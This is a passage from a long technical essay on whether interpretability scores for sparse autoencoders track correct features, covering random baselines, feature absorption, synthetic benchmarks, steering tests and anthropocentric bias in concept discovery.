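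In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. With the team's frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, and about a third of the features are active in fewer than one sample in 10,000. An SAE can therefore capture much of the activity in the data while missing most of the features.

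The synthetic test shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features but, like Chanin's, it can't test interpretability scores. For that, Korznikov and colleagues turned to Gemma-2-2B and trained three kinds of restricted SAE:

- a frozen decoder, whose feature directions stay at their random starting values
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values
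- a frozen encoder, where the directions that determine when each feature is active stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The team's main claim is that these baselines match fully trained SAEs, with interpretability scores of 0.87 against 0.90. The score is detection accuracy on 100 passages per feature, half of which activate the feature, averaged over 200 features. The baselines also came close on two other tests. Sparse probing checks whether a single feature can predict a concept such as sentiment. Causal editing checks whether swapping feature strengths can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the city's language. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features.

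| | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

### How random were the baselines?

The headline result compares the fully trained SAE with the best baseline on each test, which was the frozen decoder for sparse probing (0.69) and the soft-frozen decoder for causal editing (0.73). No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. Across all the models and layers Korznikov and colleagues tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, even though each comparison had only three training runs per SAE.

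Some of the ties in causal editing also mean little. The score averages whether an edit changes the target fact and whether it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing would get about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and was at chance in sparse probing, but still scored 0.485 on causal editing. The fully trained SAE scored only 0.527, so a baseline could come close to it without making any useful edits. On the Gemma layer in the table, however, scores were well above 0.5, and the soft-frozen decoder did about as well as the trained SAE.

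The close match in interpretability comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored 0.87 or 0.88 in a single run, depending on which part of the paper one follows. Its directions sound almost random, but they can learn a great deal. A direction d that has moved as far as the rule allows from its random start d₀ is

d = 0.8 d₀ + 0.6 u,

where u can be any direction perpendicular to d₀. Training can therefore turn each direction by up to 37 degrees. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in size, but a soft-frozen feature can reach about 0.6 with almost any target.

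Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen feature has a less than one in 10³¹⁵ chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given true feature. This rules out a close match, but not a partial one. They chose the limit of 0.8 because ordinary SAEs behaved similarly early in training. After a tenth of its training, one SAE's directions still had similarities of around 0.8 with their starting values, although its explained variance had already reached 0.82 (the final value was 0.86). Sparse probing and causal editing got only slightly worse with stricter limits of 0.9 and 0.95, but they did not report interpretability scores for those limits.

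Using either frozen decoder as a null baseline for interpretability has a more basic problem. As Chanin showed by shuffling the decoder, the score depends only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. In both baselines the encoder is trained, so the part of the SAE that the score evaluates is not random.

The frozen encoder is a better baseline for the score because it makes each feature's pattern of activity largely random. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90, so at least two thirds of its features must have scored above 0.7. If fewer had, the average would be below 0.90 even if they all scored 1 and the rest scored 0.7. A score above 0.7 is therefore modest evidence, though far stronger than the headline result suggests, with a likelihood ratio between about 2.2 and 3.3. That would raise a probability of 50% to between 69%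 and 77%.

This evidence supports the claim that the SAE learned when the feature should be active, but it doesn't show that the network uses the feature. The frozen encoder still takes its input from a trained network, so its 30% partly reflects whatever structure a random direction picks up there, as in BERT. To separate the network's contribution from the SAE's, researchers would need to combine the two designs by also scoring frozen encoders on random networks.

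In the revised version of their paper, Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE design and looking at the gap on each measure separately. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) applies the same idea to the stability of features by comparing every stability score with the score for random dictionaries. With limited compute, reconstruction could look as though training had finished while the similarity between SAEs was still within 1.5% of the random baseline.

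### Features of the data and features of the model

Random networks can score well because much of the structure an SAE finds is already in the text. Suppose an input x is a sum of sparse features of the text, so that x = Dz + ε, where z lists the strength of each feature, D contains their directions and ε is a little noise. If a layer multiplies x by random weights W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

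The random layer changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the strengths z unchanged, so they are just as sparse. An SAE could recover them from the layer's output, and its features could get the same descriptions. Real layers are not this simple, but Heap and colleagues found that small random networks with a non-linear step also preserved sparse structure. In some tests, the outputs were easier to encode sparsely than the inputs. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mostly preserve structure or create it.

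One reply is that a random network does compute something, even if it only carries each token's identity forward, so an SAE that finds a feature for "papers" has described the network correctly and deserves its high score. This is a fair defence of the SAE, but it implies that a high score can't show whether training contributed to the feature, which matters because researchers usually study a trained network to find out what it has learned.

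Features of the data can also mislead us about a network that has learned a lot. In a thought experiment from an online discussion among interpretability researchers, a network draws animals on request. Its first half works out what the user wants and summarises it in fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length. Its second half draws a picture from these numbers. An SAE trained on the second half might well find a feature for "giraffe", because requests for giraffes all produce similar numbers and usually only one animal is active at a time.

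The giraffe feature would get an excellent score, because people would recognise it immediately and it would predict which requests were for giraffes. But the second half of the network doesn't use the concept of a giraffe. It uses only the fifty numbers. If someone set them to the right values for a unicorn, it would draw a unicorn even if it had never been trained on one, and a list of animals would not help us predict that.

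Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* describes this as the difference between features of the activations and features of the model. Features of the activations concisely describe the patterns in a layer's activity. Features of the model are the ones its computations use, so they should make the connections between layers simple. A random network's activations can inherit features of the first kind from the text. The two kinds often overlap in a trained network because training favors using patterns that help with prediction. But a network of limited size can't use every pattern in its data, and the unused ones may still be visible in its activations.

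Apollo Research describes a small network that computes x² from x. Its output is a weighted sum of the activity of ten neurons in its middle layer, so only one direction in that ten-dimensional space, the one given by the weights, affects the output. The nine directions perpendicular to it are by-products of how the network builds up the curve. Apollo Research predicted that decomposing the activations would probably not find the important direction. A reader tried it with principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions with the most variation. One component came fairly close to x², but the decomposition did not help much in understanding the network.

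In a large network, thousands of such calculations might share the same neurons. Each by-product would still be active mainly when its own calculation was running, so the passages that activate it most would share a theme and its description might look reasonable. Such a feature would score well and would be missing from a random network, because the calculation that produces it comes from training. A likelihood ratio based on random networks therefore can't identify it as a by-product, because the ratio measures whether training produced a feature and doesn't directly measure whether the network uses it.

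Defenders of SAEs reply that the animal-drawing network does only one thing, whereas a language model does a huge number of things, but only a few at a time. Drawing a giraffe and completing a Latin sentence seldom happen together, so the variables for each task are sparse even if they are all active during that task. An SAE also has a limited number of features, so if animals were one topic among thousands, it might do better to learn the fifty variables than to use a thousand features on individual animals. This is plausible, but it depends on the size of the dictionary, because larger SAEs have enough features for the individual animals too.

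Another reader of the Apollo Research post accepted the examples but thought they didn't justify its title. A layer's activations contain everything the network needs to make its prediction from that point on, which makes them a good place to start. Apollo Research agrees that its argument is not a proof. Anthropic's team wrote in an update in its Transformer Circuits Thread that it kept finding interpretable features without clear evidence that they were the "true features", and it left open whether features are only a useful abstraction.

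In the x² example, the missing information is easy to get from the gradient. If h is the activity of the ten neurons and w their output weights, the output is w·h, so its gradient with respect to h is w, the direction the network uses. The gradient measures how the output would change if the activations changed. Interpretability scores based on the passages that activate a feature don't contain this information, however good the descriptions are.

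## Do high-scoring decompositions pass tests that do not depend on legibility?

Researchers can test a decomposition without relying on anyone's understanding of its features. They can check whether the right features are active on data where the concepts present are already known. They can also change a feature and see whether the network's output changes as the feature's description implies. If legibility reflects structure in the network, decompositions with high interpretability scores should tend to do well on both tests.

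### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used spelling as a known answer. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letter of a word, and trained a linear probe on its activations for each letter. They then looked for the closest feature to each probe in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. In an SAE with about 16,000 features, one feature seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, where

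F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fall on words starting with S, and recall is the share of those words that activate the feature.

The main "starts with S" feature was inactive on the word "short", even though the model can spell it. Another feature, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, was active. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But it was about five times as strong on "short" as the main feature usually was on other words, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the activation. Switching it off damaged the model's answer far more than switching off any other feature. After the team removed the S component from its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

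Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It happens when a specific "child" feature, such as "short", is active only when a more general "parent" feature is active too. The sparsity penalty causes it, and the same penalty favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square" in the coloured-shapes example. In their toy model, the parent is present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%. Let p and c be the directions of the parent and child, perpendicular and of length one, and let each feature have strength 1 when present.

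| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Code when only the parent is present | 1 × p | 1 × p |
| Code when both are present | 1 × p + 1 × c | 1.41 × (p + c)/√2 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Average total strength per input | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Absorption reduces the penalty by about 10% without worsening reconstruction. The encoder can easily produce it, for example by using the direction p − c for the parent feature, which gives 1 when only the parent is present and 0 when both parent and child are. The SAE recovered all the toy features perfectly when they were independent, but learned the absorbed version when the child depended on the parent.

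Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably misses many cases, because it only counts those where a single feature takes over and the main feature is completely inactive.

### Would an interpretability score reveal the gap?

Suppose a concept appears in 2% of passages and a feature misses half of them. Every passage that activates the feature fits its description, and the missed passages make up about 1% of the non-activating group. A detection test with 100 activating and 100 random non-activating passages would therefore contain about one missed passage. A scorer that applied the description perfectly would be right about 99.5% of the time, even though the feature's recall is only 50%.

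Researchers are more likely to find such gaps if they choose test inputs based on the description rather than the feature's activity. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* did this for 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. On average, the descriptions covered half of the inputs that activated the neurons.

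Descriptions with higher simulation scores did no better on this test (the correlation between simulation score and F1 was −0.1). One reason is that all the simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. The other is that the few random passages in a simulation test seldom include the inputs that would show a description to be too broad, as in EleutherAI's example of the word "stop".

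A better explainer could correct the spelling feature's description to "words that start with S, except *short*". The new description would be more accurate and might raise the score slightly, but the decomposition would be no better. If the network uses a single variable for "starts with S", the SAE has still split it arbitrarily between features. This matters for monitoring because a feature can be inactive in cases that clearly fit its description. Chanin and colleagues warn against relying on such a feature to detect bias or deception.

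### Board games and synthetic features

Board games provide known answers for more concepts than the 26 that spelling covers, because the list of moves determines the position of every piece. Earlier researchers had recovered the board from the activations of a network trained on Othello games and shown that they could edit that representation. According to Chanin and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues built on this work in 2024 by using chess and Othello positions to evaluate SAEs, but did not apply the tests to SAEs for language models. A network trained only on games might also be easier to decompose than one trained on text.

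Synthetic data provides a full list of the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 known directions. They made some features much more common than others, added correlations, and arranged about two thirds of the features in hierarchies like the one that causes absorption. They trained five SAE designs with 4,096 features each and measured how well each SAE feature predicted the presence of its closest true feature.

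The best SAE design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974, so the activations contained enough information to do better. The comparison is not quite fair, because the SAEs were trained without labels and had only a quarter as many features as the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs for language models are also too small to hold every feature, but should still be able to learn some of them cleanly.

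Better reconstruction again did not mean better recovery of the true features. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the activations relatively poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations better and recovered the features worse.

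The ranking of designs can depend on the set-up even when the correct answers are known. Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs on the same benchmark but used their own settings and a different measure of recovery. TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not included, came first, and Matryoshka came last.

SynthSAEBench is the most direct test of whether an SAE finds the right features, but its activations come with no text, so it can't show whether better SAEs get higher interpretability scores. Every feature in the benchmark is also a single direction, which may not be true of language models. The results therefore show that SAEs can fail under favourable conditions, but they don't measure how often legible features are wrong in practice.

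### Changing one attribute of an image

Images allow a closer comparison between legibility and correctness. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They first matched SAE features to human labels, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and scored each match by F1. Each label could match up to three features, because an SAE may split one concept across several features. This score measures legibility as agreement with human concepts. It involves no written descriptions, so it isn't an autointerpretability score.

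The team then used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one respect. In one pair, a bird's breast changed from plain to spotted while its pose and background stayed the same. In another set of pictures, the generator removed an object such as an umbrella from a scene. If the matched features really track the attribute, they should change too. The test score is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem,

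where Δ_add is the average change in the features for the added attribute, and Δ_rem is the average change in those for the removed one. A group of features counts as 1 if any of them is active and 0 if none is. If the features for "spotted" switch on and those for "plain" switch off in every pair, the score is 1 − (−1) = 2. For pictures where the generator only removes an object, Δ_add is set to zero and the maximum is 1.

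For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's outputs for bird photographs, agreement with human labels rose as the dictionary grew from 128 to 2,048 features. But the features' response to targeted changes peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. Someone who chose the dictionary that best agreed with human labels would have picked one whose features responded poorly to the attributes they seemed to represent. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, the two measures moved together on the same photographs.

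On everyday scenes, agreement with labels rose with dictionary size and then levelled off for every design. The response to targeted changes eventually fell for three of the four designs, while Matryoshka kept improving up to 2,048 features. Across all the SAEs, the two measures were positively correlated on the birds. On the everyday scenes, the correlation was close to zero when the team matched several features to each label and negative when it matched only one.

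A feature can match a label without tracking the labelled attribute if that attribute usually appears with something else. For example, a feature for water might match the label "webbed feet". Such matches are more likely in larger dictionaries because there are more features to choose from. Klotz and colleagues corrected the matching scores for this by subtracting an untrained SAE's score, but an untrained SAE may not have the same coincidental matches. Edited pictures may also differ subtly from photographs in ways that affect narrow features more than broad ones, so the editing could cause part of the fall.

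The TAPAScore passed one important check, since it was near zero for untrained SAEs and random activations. The MonoSemanticity Score, which rates a feature by how similar its activating images are, barely distinguished these baselines from trained SAEs.

### Interpretability and steering

Knowing when a feature is active doesn't show what it does. Researchers can test a feature's effect by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to a model's activations while it generates text. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues compared interpretability with steering performance across 90 SAEs, which covered three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity.

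For each SAE, the team calculated the autointerpretability score from SAEBench, a form of detection, using 1,000 features. They then steered with 100 of those features. If x is the activation, v the feature's direction and m a typical scale such as its maximum strength, steering replaces x with

x + αmv,

where α sets how hard to push. A language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text that fails completely on one gets 0 however good it is otherwise. Average scores were low, between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2.

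The team compared the two rankings of SAEs with Kendall's rank correlation. Without ties, this is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs of SAEs that both measures put in the same order, and D the number they put in opposite orders. The result was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. This means that the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

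The relationship depended on how many features were active at once. The table gives the correlation at each level of sparsity, with 15 SAEs per level.

| Active features per token | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| About 50 | 0.54 |
| About 80 | 0.35 |
| About 160 | 0.18 |
| About 320 | 0.18 |
| About 520 | −0.22 |
| About 820 | −0.05 |

The correlation was statistically significant only for the sparsest SAEs. The average correlation across the six sparsity levels was 0.17, with an interval that included zero. Researchers usually compare SAE designs at the same sparsity, and this study gives them little reason to expect the more legible design to steer better unless the SAEs are very sparse.

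Defenders of interpretability scores can reply that steering is only one use of an SAE. Someone who wants to form hypotheses about a network, or to notice unexpected behaviour, may benefit from legible features that are poor for steering. Even a weak positive correlation is a reason to pick the higher-scoring of two SAEs when their interpretability scores are all we know about them. The steering scores are also probably noisy, since the team evaluated each concept on only five instructions after using five others to choose α. Noise would make the relationship look weaker than it is.

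This reply justifies using the score when nothing better is available. But researchers who care about steering can measure it directly, and the same correlation may not hold for other goals.

Direct measures of usefulness can also be faulty. Chanin examined SAEBench's Spurious Correlation Removal test. Researchers train a classifier on biased data, for example with only male doctors, then switch off the SAE features linked to gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. With 500 features switched off, scores fell as the SAEs trained. On synthetic data, when the test removed many features, SAEs that recovered the true features better tended to score lower. A legible SAE that does badly on this test might therefore still be good.

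### Does the correlation disappear for the best steering features?

Many features have little effect on a model's output, and including them might hide a stronger link between legibility and steering. Wang and colleagues therefore selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens. Average steering scores at least doubled, to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.29 for the three models. Some of this gain may come from trying several groups of features for each SAE and keeping the one that steered best.

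Wang and colleagues report that the correlation between interpretability and usefulness vanishes after this selection. But the correlation they cite, −0.07 (interval −0.20 to 0.07), is between interpretability and each SAE's percentage gain from selection, not its steering score after selection.

Interpretability can have a near-zero correlation with the gain from selection and still correlate positively with the final steering score. Suppose SAE A is more interpretable than SAE B, and selection raises A's steering score from 0.20 to 0.40 and B's from 0.10 to 0.20. Both gain 100%, so interpretability doesn't predict the gain, but A still scores twice as high as B. The result therefore shows that legible SAEs don't benefit more from selection than others do, but not that legibility stops predicting which SAE steers best.

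The interpretability score still described each SAE as a whole. To find out whether legibility matters among the most effective features, researchers would have to compare each one's interpretability score with how well it steers.

### Testing explanations by intervention

A description can also imply a causal claim about a single unit. If a neuron represents years, changing its value should change which year the model uses. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested this in 2023 with interchange interventions, which copy a unit's value from one run of the model into another. For example, a model given "The year after 2023 is" should output 2024. If researchers replace the neuron's value with its value from "The year after 2001 is", the output should change to 2002.

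The study found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their descriptions, even though GPT-4 had scored those descriptions highly. This is strong evidence against treating a high simulation score as evidence of a neuron's causal role. The result is less relevant to SAE features. A network may spread a concept over many neurons, so that changing one has no visible effect, but SAEs are meant to gather such concepts into single features.

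Even for SAE features, the text that activates a feature can be a poor guide to what it does. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that was active on sentences about business and competition but made the model write about war when amplified. Both facts are needed to infer that the feature probably promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

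Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions based on a feature's inputs with two kinds based on its outputs. The first output-based method multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for every possible next token, then gives an explainer the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The second amplifies the feature and lists the tokens whose scores change most. Both take much less compute than searching a large collection of text for passages that activate the feature.

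The team tested all the descriptions in two ways, on about 12,000 SAE features and neurons from four models. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. In the output test, a judge picked which of three sets of text matched the description. Each set was written while the team amplified a different feature. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

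Input and output descriptions each did better on the matching test, often by a wide margin, and combining them usually gave the best results on both tests. The usual autointerpretability scores measure only success on the input side, so a decomposition can score well even if its descriptions are misleading about what its features do.

Paulo and colleagues found much the same with a score for a feature's effects, which they call intervention scoring. A language model reads text that the network wrote with the feature amplified and text it wrote normally. The score is the average of

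log p(description | amplified text) − log p(description | normal text).

If reading the amplified text raises the description's probability from 1% to 4%, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. Amplifying any feature very strongly could make it look interpretable by forcing the network to repeat one word, so the team compared features only at strengths that changed the network's predictions by the same amount.

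Fuzzing scores measure how well a feature's description picks out the right tokens, and intervention scores measure how easily the feature's effects can be described. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with lower fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores. For example, the effects of the feature for words about reputation are easier to describe than its inputs. Intervention scores were also higher for trained SAE features than for features of a randomly initialised SAE, so some directions have effects that are easier to describe than others. Discarding features with low fuzzing scores would therefore remove some of the features whose effects are easiest to describe.

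### Three different failures

Legibility and correctness can come apart in three ways, and an interpretability score treats them very differently.

| Failure | Example | Usual score | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible, but wrong about when the feature is active | The "starts with S" feature that misses "short" | High | Choose test inputs from the description |
| Legible, but causally idle | GPT-2 XL neurons whose values don't affect the concepts in their descriptions | High | Change the feature and observe the output |
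| Correct, but illegible | The reputation feature, if described by its inputs | Low | Test its effects, then describe them |

A minimum score would admit the features in the first two rows and exclude the one in the third. More careful descriptions can help correct errors about when a feature is active, but they cannot give an idle feature a causal role. Researchers should also be cautious about calling a feature idle, because it might matter in a task they did not test, or another part of the network might compensate when they change it.

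A feature that is correct but illegible is the hardest to identify, especially if neither its inputs nor its effects have a short description. Such a feature would need to reappear across training runs and affect the network consistently, while every explainer failed to describe it. Researchers usually use descriptions to choose which features to test causally, so they would be unlikely to test this one.

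## Does the criterion favour human concepts?

Suppose a team trains several decompositions of a language model, keeps the one with the highest interpretability score, and reports that most of its features correspond to things like legal citations, cities and emotions. Someone else then cites the report as evidence that the model computes with human concepts. This argument is circular, because the team would have rejected a decomposition that suggested otherwise. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) similarly complain that most interpretability research looks only for knowledge that people and machines share, and tries to fit everything else a machine knows into that overlap.

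The charge is that the criterion has an anthropocentric bias, meaning that it favours features that match human concepts whether or not the network relies on them. Let h be the share of the network's features that match familiar concepts, p the share of those features that pass an interpretability test, and q the share of unfamiliar features that pass. Then

share of familiar features after selection = hp / [hp + (1 − h)q].

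The table uses invented pass rates for a lenient test and a strict one.

| Familiar features in the network | After a lenient test (p = 90%, q = 20%) | After a strict test (p = 80%, q = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 30% | 66% | 87% |
| 50% | 82% | 94% |

A strict threshold makes the network look more human here, although it normally seems like the more careful choice. We could correct for the selection if we knew q, but estimating q would require a list of unfamiliar features that the network relies on, and legibility tests are bad at finding those.

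The charge applies to claims about how much of a network is human-like, but it has less force against the claim that a network contains some human concepts. If a feature matches a concept and changing it alters the network's output in the expected way, the network uses something close to that concept, however researchers found the feature. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the internal activity of AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess without seeing a human game. Selection by legibility doesn't account for those correspondences, but they don't show how much of AlphaZero's play depends on concepts that people lack.

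### Human, nameable and simple

People who worry about this bias often treat preferences for human concepts, for things that have a name, and for simple things as the same. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. This broad definition includes concepts known only to a few specialists, and its scope changes over time, since nobody had the concept of a smartphone a hundred years ago.

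Many human concepts have no short name in a given language. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the example of the Korean word *jeong*, which means a kind of affection that develops only over time. An explainer that writes in English would need a phrase for it, although millions of people understand the concept.

A feature can be simple in the sense that it is easy to describe or in the sense that it is easy for a network to compute, and these can differ. XOR can be defined in a few words, but computing it requires a non-linear step. A weighted sum of twenty pixel values takes only one linear step, but a full description has to list all twenty weights.

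| Feature | Human concept | Short English name | Easy for a network to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "papers" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Affection that develops only over time | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Exactly one of two inputs is true | Yes | Yes (XOR) | Less so |
| A weighted sum of twenty pixels | No | No | Yes |

These preferences need different remedies. Longer descriptions or new words would reduce a bias toward things with names, but they wouldn't help with a pattern that no evaluator can recognise. A preference for simplicity might even be justified, as it often is in science, if simplicity is measured in a way that suits the network and not just English.

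Interpretability scores also differ in how much each preference affects them. Detection and fuzzing penalise features that are hard to put into words, while intruder detection penalises only patterns that the evaluator doesn't recognise. Colin and colleagues found that people score features higher in models that group things as people do, which suggests that recognition favours human categories too.

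### Where the bias can enter

The choice of data can hide unfamiliar features before anyone scores them. Schut and colleagues fed AlphaZero positions from its own games and from games between grandmasters, and used 17,184 positions to estimate the rank of each set of activations (the number of independent directions they span). In two late layers, the activations from AlphaZero's own games had the higher rank. Researchers who used only human games would therefore miss some directions in those layers, however fairly they scored the rest. As raw inputs, AlphaZero's positions had the lower rank, so the extra directions don't simply reflect more varied positions.

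A fixed list of concepts is an even stronger filter. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, compared units in image networks with a list of labelled colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each unit, it compared the region where the unit was most active with the region that a person had labelled. The score was the intersection over union,

IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one region.

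According to Freiesleben, a unit needed an IoU of only 0.04 to count as a detector for a concept. If each region covers 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough, because 8/192 is about 0.042. The best examples in the paper had an IoU of at most 0.3, which means that less than half of each region overlaps if the regions are the same size. In the most interpretable network, only a small fraction of units passed, and about a quarter of the concepts had a matching unit. Up to 37 units matched "airplane".

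Network Dissection can't discover a concept that is missing from its list. If a unit responds to an unlisted texture that is common on aircraft, the method will either label it an airplane detector or leave it unlabelled. But Bau and colleagues also found that units matched the list better than rotated versions of the same units did. Both were scored against the same list, so the list's bias doesn't explain the difference. Network Dissection therefore gives fairly good evidence that some units are special, but much weaker evidence about what they represent.

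Autointerpretability replaced the fixed list with any description a language model can write. This is a great improvement, but the explainer usually receives only a few dozen short passages and must summarise them briefly. It is likely to propose patterns that people often write about, and a one-sentence limit may force it to omit conditions and exceptions. Hewitt and colleagues ask us to imagine having no word for "house" and having to describe one whenever we mentioned it. The concept would be the same, but it would seem much more complicated under a one-sentence limit.

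An accurate description can still get a low score if the scorer can't apply it. A rule that needs arithmetic is harder to apply than "mentions a city", even if it fits the feature's activity exactly. Any score threshold then excludes more of the features whose descriptions are hard to apply, as in the table of pass rates. If unfamiliar features passed each of six stages at 80% of the rate for familiar ones, they would pass all six at 0.8⁶, or about 26%, of the familiar features' rate.

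The last filter is the choice of which features to publish. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) describe a common kind of paper on explainable AI (XAI), in which researchers present attractive pictures and invite readers to agree that the pictures look as expected. Over time, they argue, researchers fit their methods to human intuition. They distinguish an explanation, which gives the actual reasons for a decision, from a justification, which gives good reasons for it. A familiar feature makes a convincing justification, so readers may not ask for evidence that it is also the explanation.

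### Predictive features that people do not use

This would matter little if networks used only human concepts. Freiesleben argues against the common assumption that they must, because they perform tasks for which people need those concepts. A network could correctly tell sweaters from shoes by their defining shapes, or by other cues that people use, such as shoelaces. It could also do so by a texture that is typical of sweaters but that people ignore, or by an accident of the dataset, such as the background.

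Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail, suggest that networks use cues that people ignore. For example, noise too faint for people to see can make an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues argued that many of the features responsible for such failures are reliable. According to Freiesleben's account of their view, these features predict the right label on new images as well as on the training images, even though people don't use them.

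The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in a 2020 response that we need a theory of artefacts to understand adversarial examples. He also discussed what such features could mean for the debate over natural kinds, which are categories that exist independently of human purposes. A texture that reliably marks sweaters might be a real regularity that people have overlooked, or a by-product of how cameras and networks process images. Freiesleben considers it an open question what these features are and whether people could ever understand them.

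Whether the texture is a natural kind or an artefact matters less for choosing a decomposition than for learning about sweaters from the network. The network relies on the texture either way, so a decomposition that leaves it out describes the network incompletely.

Freiesleben also gives evidence that some learned features are human concepts. A method called TCAV trains a classifier to find the direction in activation space that separates images with a concept from images without it, then tests whether moving along that direction changes the network's predictions. It showed that one network used red, yellow and blue to recognise fire engines. However, TCAV requires example images of the concept, so researchers can't use it to find a concept they don't already have. Methods like this can add evidence for human concepts but not for unfamiliar ones, so the literature may overstate the share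 of learned features that are human concepts.

Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both concepts that people use and concepts that they don't. He speculates, without giving a count, that there are many more useful concepts of the second kind. He is most sceptical of the claim that single units represent human concepts. He holds that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing or changing it affects the concept's role in the prediction. In a follow-up to Network Dissection, removing units that matched a concept reduced performance on the relevant class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case.

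A small loss is weaker evidence than Freiesleben suggests, because if a network spreads "airplane" across 37 units, removing one should do little damage. He expects that removing all 37 would also do little, but he has not shown this. His objection to single units does not apply to SAE features, but they must still meet his two conditions, and a good description is relevant only to the first.

His evidence also comes mostly from image classifiers that learned from labelled examples. Freiesleben and König add that people share concepts partly because they need to communicate, whereas training does not require a network to communicate. This argument applies less to language models, because they learn to predict text that people wrote to communicate, and predicting it well should require many of the writers' concepts. Freiesleben expects generative models to represent concepts better than classifiers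 do. But language models may also use other features, and a network trained on human text can predict it in unfamiliar ways.

### An unexpected way to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out in detail how a small network used features that few people would have guessed. The network was a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 30 gives 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

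People usually add in columns and carry digits. The network instead turned each number a into a set of waves, cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), where

wₖ = 2πk / 113.

For each frequency k, this places the numbers around a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which the network did with the trigonometric identity

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

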